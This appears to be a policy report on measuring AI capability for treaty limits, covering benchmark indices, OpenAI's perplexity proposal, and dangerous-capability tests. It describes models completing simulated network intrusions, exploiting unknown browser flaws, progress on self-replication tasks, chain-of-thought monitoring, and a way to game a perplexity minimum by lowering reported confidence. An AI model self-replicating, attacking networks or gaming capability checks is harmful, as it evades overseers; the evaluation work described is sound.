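However, the remaining variation follows a pattern. Claude models tend to do better than the formula predicts on a coding test and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models show the reverse. One number can't record such differences, and a similar difference in a dangerous field could matter a great deal.

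Epoch's 59 benchmarks include two direct tests of hacking, Cybench and ExploitBench, and no obvious test of help with biological weapons. Suppose two models take the same 30 tests, each with a slope of 0.1, and score the same on all but the two hacking tests, where one gets 20 per cent and the other 80. The second model is about 28 index points better at hacking, but its lead averaged over all 30 tests is less than two points, well within the usual interval.

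Claude Mythos Preview, the model that caused the most alarm about hacking in 2026, shows how such a gap can go unnoticed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security benchmarks into a separate cyber index. The version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they had seen results for a weaker early version of Mythos Preview and partly because several of the tests were nearly saturated. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, that early version has a cyber score but no general one, so a ceiling on the general index could not have been applied to it.

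The newer tests that Epoch credited with exposing the gap, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, may not stay useful for long either. They measure whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. By September, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. Epoch also knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, which an attacker has to do before exploiting them.

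Indices for separate fields would be a better basis for a ceiling aimed at one danger. However, Epoch scales its current ones to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so reviewers can see when one model jumps ahead in cyber ability, but not whether cyber ability as a whole is growing faster than mathematical ability.

Epoch also warns that highly specialised models may get low general scores despite being very capable in their own field. A model trained mainly on DNA sequences might be unable to attempt most of the 59 tests and so get no score. The revoked American order set a separate, lower compute trigger for such models, and a treaty with a general capability ceiling would also need a separate limit for them.

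## Pretraining loss as a shared measure: the figures developers have published

Time horizons and composite indices both depend on people continuing to write harder tests, while pretraining loss requires no test questions. A developer has the model predict each next token in text it has never seen, and records the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average error is the model's log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, and a lower value means better predictions. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers base common limits on this measure.

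### From predictions to a score

If a model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 per cent. The logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, so the log-perplexity is 2.30/3, or 0.77. Perplexity is *e* raised to that number, here about 2.2, and is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. In an example from HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開、2027年の技術革新ラッシュを見据え開発制限を提唱* (2026), a model that narrows the next token to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and one that predicts every token with certainty has a perplexity of 1. Their log-perplexities are 2.3 and 0.

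Small differences in the score compound over a passage, because the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model that scores 0.76 typically gives a 100-token passage a probability about 3 million times higher than a model that scores 0.91 does.

### OpenAI's figures and proposal

Pachocki's post *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, gives the company's internal scores from GPT-3.5 onwards. The third column of the table converts each score into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the right token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

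| Base model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An unnamed model | About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open mathematics problems |
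| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New but unknown |

OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code that it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on these numbers most. He admits that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data, and that this shows how much the choice of text matters.

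He argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while later training and prompting mostly bring them out. GPT-4 largely saturated the benchmarks from GPT-3's time, but he expects log-perplexity to stay informative no matter how much of the research AI takes over.

Pachocki wants limits soon because he thinks research on pretraining could speed up as suddenly as AI's progress in mathematics did, perhaps as soon as 2027. OpenAI had given its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 began answering questions that some of the staff had long thought about. He thinks pretraining researchers have also missed simple ideas for years. OpenAI attributes a steep improvement in its 2026 scores mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, but AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models.

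Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Lower log-perplexity means a better model, so a capability ceiling expressed this way is a minimum score. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers would then set further limits in the same way.

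Pachocki expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose that range as the limit. He wants developers to have shared norms for evaluating models in that range, and for testing the safety arguments about them, by the time anyone first uses one. PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. The post also doesn't define the milestone or specify how developers would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

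A second statement followed on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) attributes it to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations to define capability thresholds. It says the test for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because more capable models have become harder to monitor, and accepts that applying such standards will take some judgement.

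OpenAI has proposed a limit on how smart AI becomes relative to people. To express that limit in log-perplexity, the parties would need a human score for comparison, and neither post gives one. A human score would also be hard to interpret, because good programmers rarely practise guessing the next fragment of someone else's code. Still, OpenAI has named a unit, which Amodei has not done for his own capability thresholds.

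### Microsoft's figure and the tokenizer problem

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, soon announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text and was "in the same ballpark as the GPT-5.6 Sol base model". thezvi reproduces his statement. Suleyman called the numbers directly comparable because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text and the two companies' models use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

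PYMNTS reports him as saying that labs' scores are not directly comparable. He did give that warning about other developers, but he made an exception for Microsoft and OpenAI, calling Microsoft's access to OpenAI's test text a special case. He said that wider comparisons would need different text and probably a different unit, because labs use different tokenizers.

Log-perplexity is hard to compare across tokenizers because it is an average per token, and tokens vary in length. Suppose Arden's and Brell's models are both tested on the same 1,200-byte file (a byte is about one character of English text or code). Both models give the whole file a probability of *e*⁻³⁰⁰, so they predict it equally well. But Arden's tokenizer splits the file into 400 tokens, and Brell's splits it into 300.

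| | Arden | Brell |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 400 | 300 |
| Total error | 300 | 300 |
| Log-perplexity | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.36 | 0.36 |

On OpenAI's scale, Arden's model would seem capable of solving open mathematics problems, while Brell's would look slightly worse than GPT-3.5. If the agreed minimum were 0.80, only Arden would be in breach.

Bits per byte, the unit Suleyman suggests, corrects for this by dividing the total error by the length of the original file:

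bits per byte = (*L* × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Dividing the error by ln 2 converts it into bits. The result is the size the file would be if compressed using the model's predictions, which is why Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor.

Developers still have to test on the same text. If each used its own code, the one with the most repetitive code would get the best score. Even shared text can favour one developer. If OpenAI's models had trained on other parts of the same codebase, they would have an advantage over Microsoft's on this snapshot because they had been trained on code in the same house style. In that case 0.819 would understate how well MAI-2 Base predicts other text. A treaty body would do better to assemble text from many sources and languages, then keep it secret.

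Tokenizers may also affect OpenAI's own series. thezvi mentions a concern that the graph doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the code into 10 per cent fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would equal 1.01 with the new tokenizer. A later model that also scored 0.91 would have improved on GPT-4 by more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the whole series in bits per byte.

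### Advantages over counting operations

Log-perplexity reflects the efficiency gains that weaken a compute cap. If two developers use the same training compute, the one with better algorithms or cleaner data will normally get a model with lower log-perplexity, so the measure roughly tracks effective compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a post quoted by thezvi, isn't sure perplexity is exactly the right measure but thinks it is much better than compute alone, because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from compute efficiency.

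Pretraining loss also avoids most of the accounting disputes about a FLOP total. Reviewers wouldn't have to decide whether failed runs, discarded synthetic data or a larger teacher model belong in the count, because whatever helped the model learn to predict text affects its loss.

Developers can measure log-perplexity as often as they like during pretraining by pausing to test a saved copy of the model, so they would know when they were approaching a limit. The last readings are harder to interpret because developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model towards the end of a run, which can lower log-perplexity quickly.

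This partly answers MIRI's complaint that capability limits come too late. MIRI accepts that scaling laws can predict a model's loss, but objects that no one can tell from the loss how dangerous the model will be. If a treaty set its limit in terms of loss, developers would only need to predict loss. The parties to the treaty would have to judge what level of loss is dangerous when they chose the limit.

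Testing would also take little compute or time. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to predict 10 million tokens, which would take one H100 chip a little over an hour at half its peak speed. By comparison, METR's time-horizon tests take at least a week or two.

### Abilities added after pretraining

The measure's most serious weakness is visible in OpenAI's own data. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same score, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 are also close. Apart from GPT-4.5, a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 apparently came from post-training and models that reason at length. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

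Over the same period, Epoch AI's index rose by 29 points and METR's 50% time horizon grew about a hundredfold. If states had agreed in 2023 on a minimum score for base models, reviewers in December 2025 would have found GPT-5.2 barely closer to it than GPT-4 was. They would also have ranked the older GPT-4.5 as stronger than GPT-5.2.

Pachocki lists this among the measure's weaknesses and gives the same reason, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. He would presumably reply that GPT-4 already had the underlying ability, since its skill at reasoning in steps prompted OpenAI to develop reasoning models. But if so, OpenAI needed years to bring that ability out. A model at 0.76 may also have abilities that nobody has yet brought out, and developers could keep bringing them out without crossing a limit at 0.70.

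So a limit on log-perplexity would still loosen over time, as a compute cap does, but only through progress after pretraining. It would also encourage developers to move work into that later stage. A company close to the limit could leave most code out of pretraining, score poorly on a test made of code, and teach the model to program afterwards. Pachocki himself says new methods can blur the line between the two stages. The parties would need to specify which saved copy of a model counts as the base model, and they would need a second measure for the finished product.

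### An unknown floor and an uncertain link to danger

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero on real text, because people could have written the next word or line differently. The lowest achievable score is the text's inherent unpredictability, and Pachocki says nobody knows what that minimum is for OpenAI's data. As models approach it, he expects smaller drops in the score to go with larger gains in intelligence.

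This matters when parties judge how close a model is to a limit. The table below shows a fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 under two invented floors, assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute removes 30 per cent of a model's excess loss over the floor and that effective compute at the frontier grows fifteenfold a year.

| Floor | Share of the remaining excess removed | Effective compute needed | Time |
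|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 17% | 3× | 5 months |
| 0.60 | 38% | 21× | 13 months |

Reviewers could extrapolate from recent scores without knowing the floor, but only roughly. The scores of OpenAI's base models seem to have fallen from about 0.91 for GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to about 0.82 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026. At that pace, a fall of 0.06 would take about four months.

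A model's abilities at a given score are also uncertain. Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that particular abilities would appear at particular scores. He doesn't know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70, and thinks developers may not be testing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in a comment that thezvi reproduces that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

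The evidence linking log-perplexity to ability comes from a handful of OpenAI models. thezvi doesn't doubt that mathematical results improved when the company switched to the model with a log-perplexity of 0.76, but asks how much of the correlation exists because everything about AI improves over time. Results from GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that log-perplexity explains only part of a model's ability. A fairer test would apply the same post-training to several base models with different scores, then measure their abilities in each dangerous field. No one has published such a test on frontier models.

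### Errors that an average hides

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) raise a more technical objection in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. The five Google DeepMind researchers were studying whether perplexity is a good way to choose between models. They published in January, ten months before Pachocki's post, so they were not replying to him.

The researchers first proved that if a model of a common type can copy some very long string of zeros and ones with confidence, there must be another long string that it copies wrongly while its log-perplexity stays close to zero. The second string can differ from the first by a single digit. That change barely affects the model's predictions, so it reproduces the original string and gets one digit wrong. Log-perplexity is averaged over all the digits, so one mistake hardly raises it. The researchers saw the same pattern in a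 small model they trained and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The reverse case, in which a possibly large gain in insight barely lowers the loss, is more worrying for a capability ceiling. Suppose one token in every thousand contains the difficult idea in a piece of code, and a new model gives that token a probability of 50 per cent where the old one gave 1 per cent. If nothing else changes, log-perplexity falls by (ln 50)/1,000, or about 0.004, which is a fifteenth of the drop from 0.76 to 0.70.

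The second result concerns confidence. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is always equally confident. With accuracy *a* and confidence *c*, its log-perplexity is

*L* = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln (1 − *c*)

| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 99% | 0.47 |
| 85% | 85% | 0.42 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 |

The overconfident model in the second row is more accurate than the model in the third but scores worse, because its few mistakes carry such large penalties. It would need to be about 93 per cent accurate to match the score in the first row.

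The researchers tested how often this happens in training by teaching a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On strings of up to 16 digits, the length used in training, the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy was −0.94, so copies with lower log-perplexity usually gave better answers. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was +0.31, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst log-perplexities.

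These were toy tasks, and they don't show that OpenAI's ranking of its base models is wrong. The results support using pretraining loss as a measure for text like the training data. But they are a reason to be careful about relying on it for unfamiliar problems, such as an attack nobody has tried before, which matter most for a safety limit.

The fourth row of the table suggests that a developer could cheat to stay above a minimum score by lowering the model's reported confidence without changing any of its answers. Reviewers with the full probabilities could catch the simple version of this trick by adjusting the confidence level until the score was as low as possible, then using that score.

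According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about trends in AI and compute, is concerned that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but accepts that it's possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data. Random error is unlikely to explain a drop as large as this year's, since every model was predicting the same snapshot and an unusually easy or hard passage would affect them all. A bias that grew over time is more plausible. For example, if OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the snapshot, later models trained on similar output would predict it more accurately. Outsiders can't investigate either possibility without the text.

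### Who has published, and who could check

By early December, OpenAI and Microsoft were the only developers known to have given pretraining loss figures. Hindustan Times found none from other labs on 23 November, and International Business Times Australia reported no responses from them, but neither outlet mentioned a refusal. A shared limit would need at least Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit to agree.

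thezvi called on Anthropic, Google and the rest to publish, and said it would be fine at first if the numbers weren't comparable between companies, because the path within each family of models matters most. That would be enough for a stocktake to see whether progress is speeding up. It would not be enough to enforce a common minimum, which depends on identifying the single lowest score in the world. Cotra of METR also hopes other companies will follow, and calls perplexity a natural metric to set limits around.

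Nobody outside the companies can confirm the two published figures, because the test text is private and developers of closed models usually sell access to the finished product without releasing the base model or its full probabilities. An inspector could bring secret text to the developer's site and measure the model's loss without taking a copy of the model, but would have to trust that the developer had supplied the right one. Open-weight models are easier to check if the developer releases the base version, because anyone can download it and test it on any text. Outsiders could check models from some of the leading Chinese developers this way without the developers' cooperation.

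Commercial secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding these figures now that OpenAI has published its own. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing helps competitors see where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Nathan Calvin, another commentator quoted by thezvi, suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic already contains equivalent scores, although he says he has no inside information.

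Anthropic may have a legal reason to wait before releasing the figures. It listed its shares on 19 November, and American securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December. Investors could also ask why the company left the figures out of its listing documents, and could challenge every choice behind them. thezvi thinks these risks might well prevent Anthropic from releasing the figures before 14 December.

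## Tests that measure distance to a prohibited capability

Pretraining loss is a smooth measure, but nobody knows which value is dangerous. Dangerous-capability tests start with a specific harm, such as an AI system breaking into a company's network on its own, and measure how much of it a model can already do. Testers can report the result as a yes-or-no finding or, like Iran's breakout time, as a distance from the prohibited capability.

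A yes-or-no finding doesn't warn reviewers that a prohibited capability is close. Suppose Arden's best model can carry out a tenth of a prohibited attack at one periodic review and nine tenths at the next. Reviewers would find Arden in compliance both times, though its developers might have a model that can carry out the whole attack a few weeks after the second review.

A yes-or-no test also encourages disputes over the definition of the prohibited capability. When only a "yes" has consequences, a developer close to the threshold benefits from a narrow reading of the definition, while its rivals benefit from a broad one. A graded score doesn't end that dispute, but it lowers the stakes because everyone can see the score rising before it reaches the disputed point.

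### How developers' own thresholds have worked

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the level above "High". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

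OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. In early August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then in development. On 18 August it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company confirmed that Astra met the threshold on 1 September and released the model two days later.

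The move from High to Critical took about seven months, and outsiders got less than a month's notice. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in between, was also graded High, but the grade didn't show whether the model had barely crossed that threshold or nearly reached the next. "Cannot rule out" served as an improvised extra grade, and a useful one, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

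The evidence for the designation shows how much the designation depends on wording. OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect ExploitBench score might reflect answers the model had seen in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

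That is strong evidence about a few systems, but the definition requires "many". OpenAI took the cautious reading and applied the label. That choice was easier because Critical triggers stronger safeguards, and the company could still release the model once it judged them sufficient. A developer whose model would become illegal at the same threshold would have good reason to ask how many systems the definition requires.

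Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns giving people with only basic technical training significant help with known weapons. CB-2 concerns giving expert teams significant help with new weapons that could do far more damage. A model could improve a great deal between the two levels without its status changing. Both levels also depend on what counts as significant help.

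In the Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect says nine of the twelve leading AI companies have thresholds for extra caution. He complains that companies change the thresholds as competition intensifies and that no common benchmark exists. Without one, a stocktake could not add up or compare "High" findings from different companies, even if every company applied its own policy honestly.

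### Steps completed in a simulated attack

The UK's AISI has a more informative test, a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts by exploring the network and must then reach a protected database and steal the data. This takes 32 steps, including stealing passwords, moving from one machine to another and figuring out how unfamiliar programs work. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring method that groups the steps into nine milestones.

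Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

If Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts and completed all 32 in three of them, its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. The model could already carry out the whole attack, even though its average was ten steps short. At that success rate, an attacker with five tries would have an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once. Reviewers would need both the average, which gives warning before any model finishes, and the completion rate, which matters more afterwards.

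Ten attempts are also too few to measure a completion rate well. If two versions of a model both had a true success rate of 45 per cent, their results would still differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of ten-attempt comparisons. The rise from 3 to 6 could therefore be partly luck. However, the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had done that before.

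The score cannot go above 32 steps, even if a model has more dangerous capabilities than the test covers. The simulated network had no security staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI is building simulations with active defences. If an agreement prohibited attacks on defended networks, reviewers would need those tests to measure how close a model was to being able to carry them out.

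### Component skills and the whole task

When no model has a capability, testers can measure the skills it would require. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) does this for self-replication, one of the behaviours that the red lines campaign wants to ban. To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own weights and computing power, install the copy and keep it running. AISI's tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

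In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. A yes-or-no test of self-replication would probably have shown none of this large, gradual change.

But a model that averages 60 per cent across the four stages could complete the whole chain far less often. If it succeeded at each stage 60 per cent of the time, independently, it would complete the chain in 13 per cent of attempts. If its success rates were 90, 90, 40 and 20 per cent, the average would still be 60, but it would complete the chain in only 6 per cent. AISI's results resemble the uneven case, since models did best at getting money and computing power and struggled to install themselves and stay running. Reviewers should therefore publish a score for each stage and pay most attention to the lowest.

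The same arithmetic explains why a capability can seem to arrive suddenly. The table shows the chance of completing a 32-step attack if every step is equally hard and one failure ends the attempt.

| Success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

Raising the success rate on each step from 90 to 98 per cent takes the whole attack from rarely succeeding to an even chance of success. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often try again after a failure, so the table shows a general pattern and cannot predict a particular model's results.

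Tests of whole chains have the opposite problem, because they don't measure the stages after the point where a model gets stuck. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, because it got stuck in the office network. AISI therefore could not tell how well it would have handled the industrial part. Testers could measure that by starting the model past the obstacle.

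Google DeepMind's researchers faced a similar problem in 2024 when they tested the company's Gemini models in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The models failed many of the longer tasks completely. A pass rate near zero would have hidden any differences, so the researchers divided tasks into milestones and gave credit for partial progress. The weakness of this method is that the score depends on which milestones someone chooses. If nine of ten milestones come in the easy first half of a task, a model can score 90 per cent and still be far from finishing.

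Tests of component skills are therefore better at showing that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. A model won't complete the task if it can't do a necessary stage or find a way around it, but it may do well on every stage separately and still fail to put them together. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, which test single skills, but finished the simulated attack in 30 per cent of attempts. AISI also found in 2025 that models could retrieve the DNA sequences for a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) but often failed to join them in the right order.

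### Help for novices in a laboratory

Some prohibited capabilities are things a person can do with a model's help, so testing the model alone can't measure them. An uplift trial compares people who use AI with similar people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory work. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and were given the goals of five tasks but no instructions. Together, the tasks model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

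Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions.

| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
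| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

AI did not significantly increase the share of people who finished the core tasks, so the trial's yes-or-no result was "no". The graded results are less reassuring. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined all the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is suggestive at best, because its range includes no effect and Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial.

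AISI found that novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet. Given written tests like this, some reviewers might have expected a much larger effect in the laboratory. Odds ratios look larger than ratios of success rates, so the written and laboratory results are not directly comparable, but the contrast is still informative. In the laboratory, people also needed manual skill and the right materials, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences or reagents. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

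An uplift trial measures the real danger more directly than any benchmark, but it is slow and needs many participants. If 6 per cent of people succeed without AI, researchers need roughly 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and by then METR's time horizon for the best models had more than tripled. A stocktake could use such trials every few years to check how well cheaper tests predict real harm, but not to track each new model.

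### The share of AI research that AI leads

Anthropic has published a measure of automated AI research that it says is meant to show how close the industry is to recursive self-improvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* defines recursive self-improvement as a model building its successor with full autonomy. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0 a task involves no AI, and at level 3 AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4 AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no human takes part.

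The share of research and development at level 4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas Anthropic measured had reached level 5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

A test that measures distance to a prohibited capability gives better warning than a finding that AI research is not yet fully automated. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR objects that Anthropic's argument in its February risk report leaves out how much AI could speed up research before automation is complete. If AI takes over a share *s* of the working time and does that part almost instantly, research speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*).

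| Share of working time automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 90% | 10× |
| 99% | 100× |

At level 4 a person still supervises, so the actual speedup from Anthropic's 26 per cent is probably below 1.35×. The table also shows that equal increases in the index don't add equal danger, since most of the acceleration comes from the last few points. The table leaves out any new research that becomes worthwhile only because AI reduces the effort required.

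The index is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate work done by AI. Epoch AI has proposed a common list of AI research tasks, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Companies could then rate the same tasks, but someone would still have to measure how well AI performs each one.

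Outsiders can't check such figures with ordinary benchmarks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that public tests don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees'. Those evaluators could rate a random sample of the same records and publish how often they disagreed.

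### Turning a score into a margin

Delegates can't do much with "16 steps out of 32" unless they know how soon the limit might arrive. Reviewers can express the remaining distance in points, in months or in effective compute. If a score rises by *r* points a year while effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor *G* a year, a gap of *d* points equals

*d* / *r* years, or a factor of *G* to the power *d*/*r* in effective compute.

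Suppose that in February 2026 states had set a ceiling of 20 steps on the average score in The Last Ones. The best model at the time, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Suppose also that the best score had been rising by 8 steps a year, an invented rate, and that effective compute was growing fifteenfold a year. Opus 4.6 would then have been 4 steps below the ceiling, equivalent to 6 months of progress or a 3.9-fold increase in effective compute. On a smooth trend, each of these figures can be converted into the other two.

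Two months later, Mythos Preview scored 22, which exceeded the ceiling. Based on the trend, the expected rise was 1.3 steps, but the score rose by 6. The table compares how much of each margin remained under two explanations for the jump. A margin below 1× in effective compute is a breach.

| Margin left in April | If the cause was a much larger training run | If the cause was a better method |
|---|---|---|
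| Steps | −2 | −2 |
| Months left on February's forecast | 4 | 4 |
| Effective compute, with efficiency on its February trend | 0.5× | 2.5× |

The forecast in months was wrong under both explanations. The margin in effective compute would have been right if Anthropic had trained a much larger model, since six steps at the old rate correspond to nine months of growth, or a factor of 7.6. If a better method caused the jump, reviewers would have believed they still had room. In principle a better method counts as a gain in effective compute, but reviewers would learn the size of that gain only from the model's score. Outsiders have no reliable figure for Mythos Preview's training compute, so they can't tell which column is closer to the truth.

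Even a growth rate that looks robust can forecast poorly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February it had revised this to 4.7 months. The revision would have cut a margin of two doublings from 16 months to about 9. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any single model. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends.

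The estimated time to a threshold also depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Anthropic's index rose by about 25 points in six months. If it continued in a straight line from August, AI would lead half of the company's research in just under six months. If it followed an S-curve, like the one METR fits to task lengths, that would take less than two months. Two data points aren't enough to tell which is right, so a margin given in months should come with a range that covers both.

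Reviewers should treat the score as the finding and the other two figures as forecasts based on it. In a stocktake, they could publish all three and investigate any large disagreement between them, since that is often the earliest sign that the pace of progress has changed.

### How wide a safety margin should be

A capability ceiling needs a warning threshold below it. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) advise developers and governments to design thresholds with enough margin to cover uncertainty about the risk and the safeguards. They call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, so even a perfectly accurate capability test would not remove the need for a margin.

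The width depends on how wrong a test can be, how often testers repeat it and how long a response takes:

margin = measurement error + *r* × (time between tests + time to respond)

In this example, the ceiling is again 20 steps, with a possible error of 2 steps, a test every three months and three months to respond. If progress is 8 steps a year, the margin has to be 2 + 8 × 0.5 = 6 steps, which puts the warning line at 14. Opus 4.6 would already have crossed that line in February. That would have been a useful warning, but if progress continued at the pace of the following two months, 3 steps a month, the margin would have to be 2 + 3 × 6 = 20 steps, leaving no room under the ceiling. Parties that expect progress that fast would do better to shorten the response time by agreeing in advance on what will happen when a model crosses the warning line.

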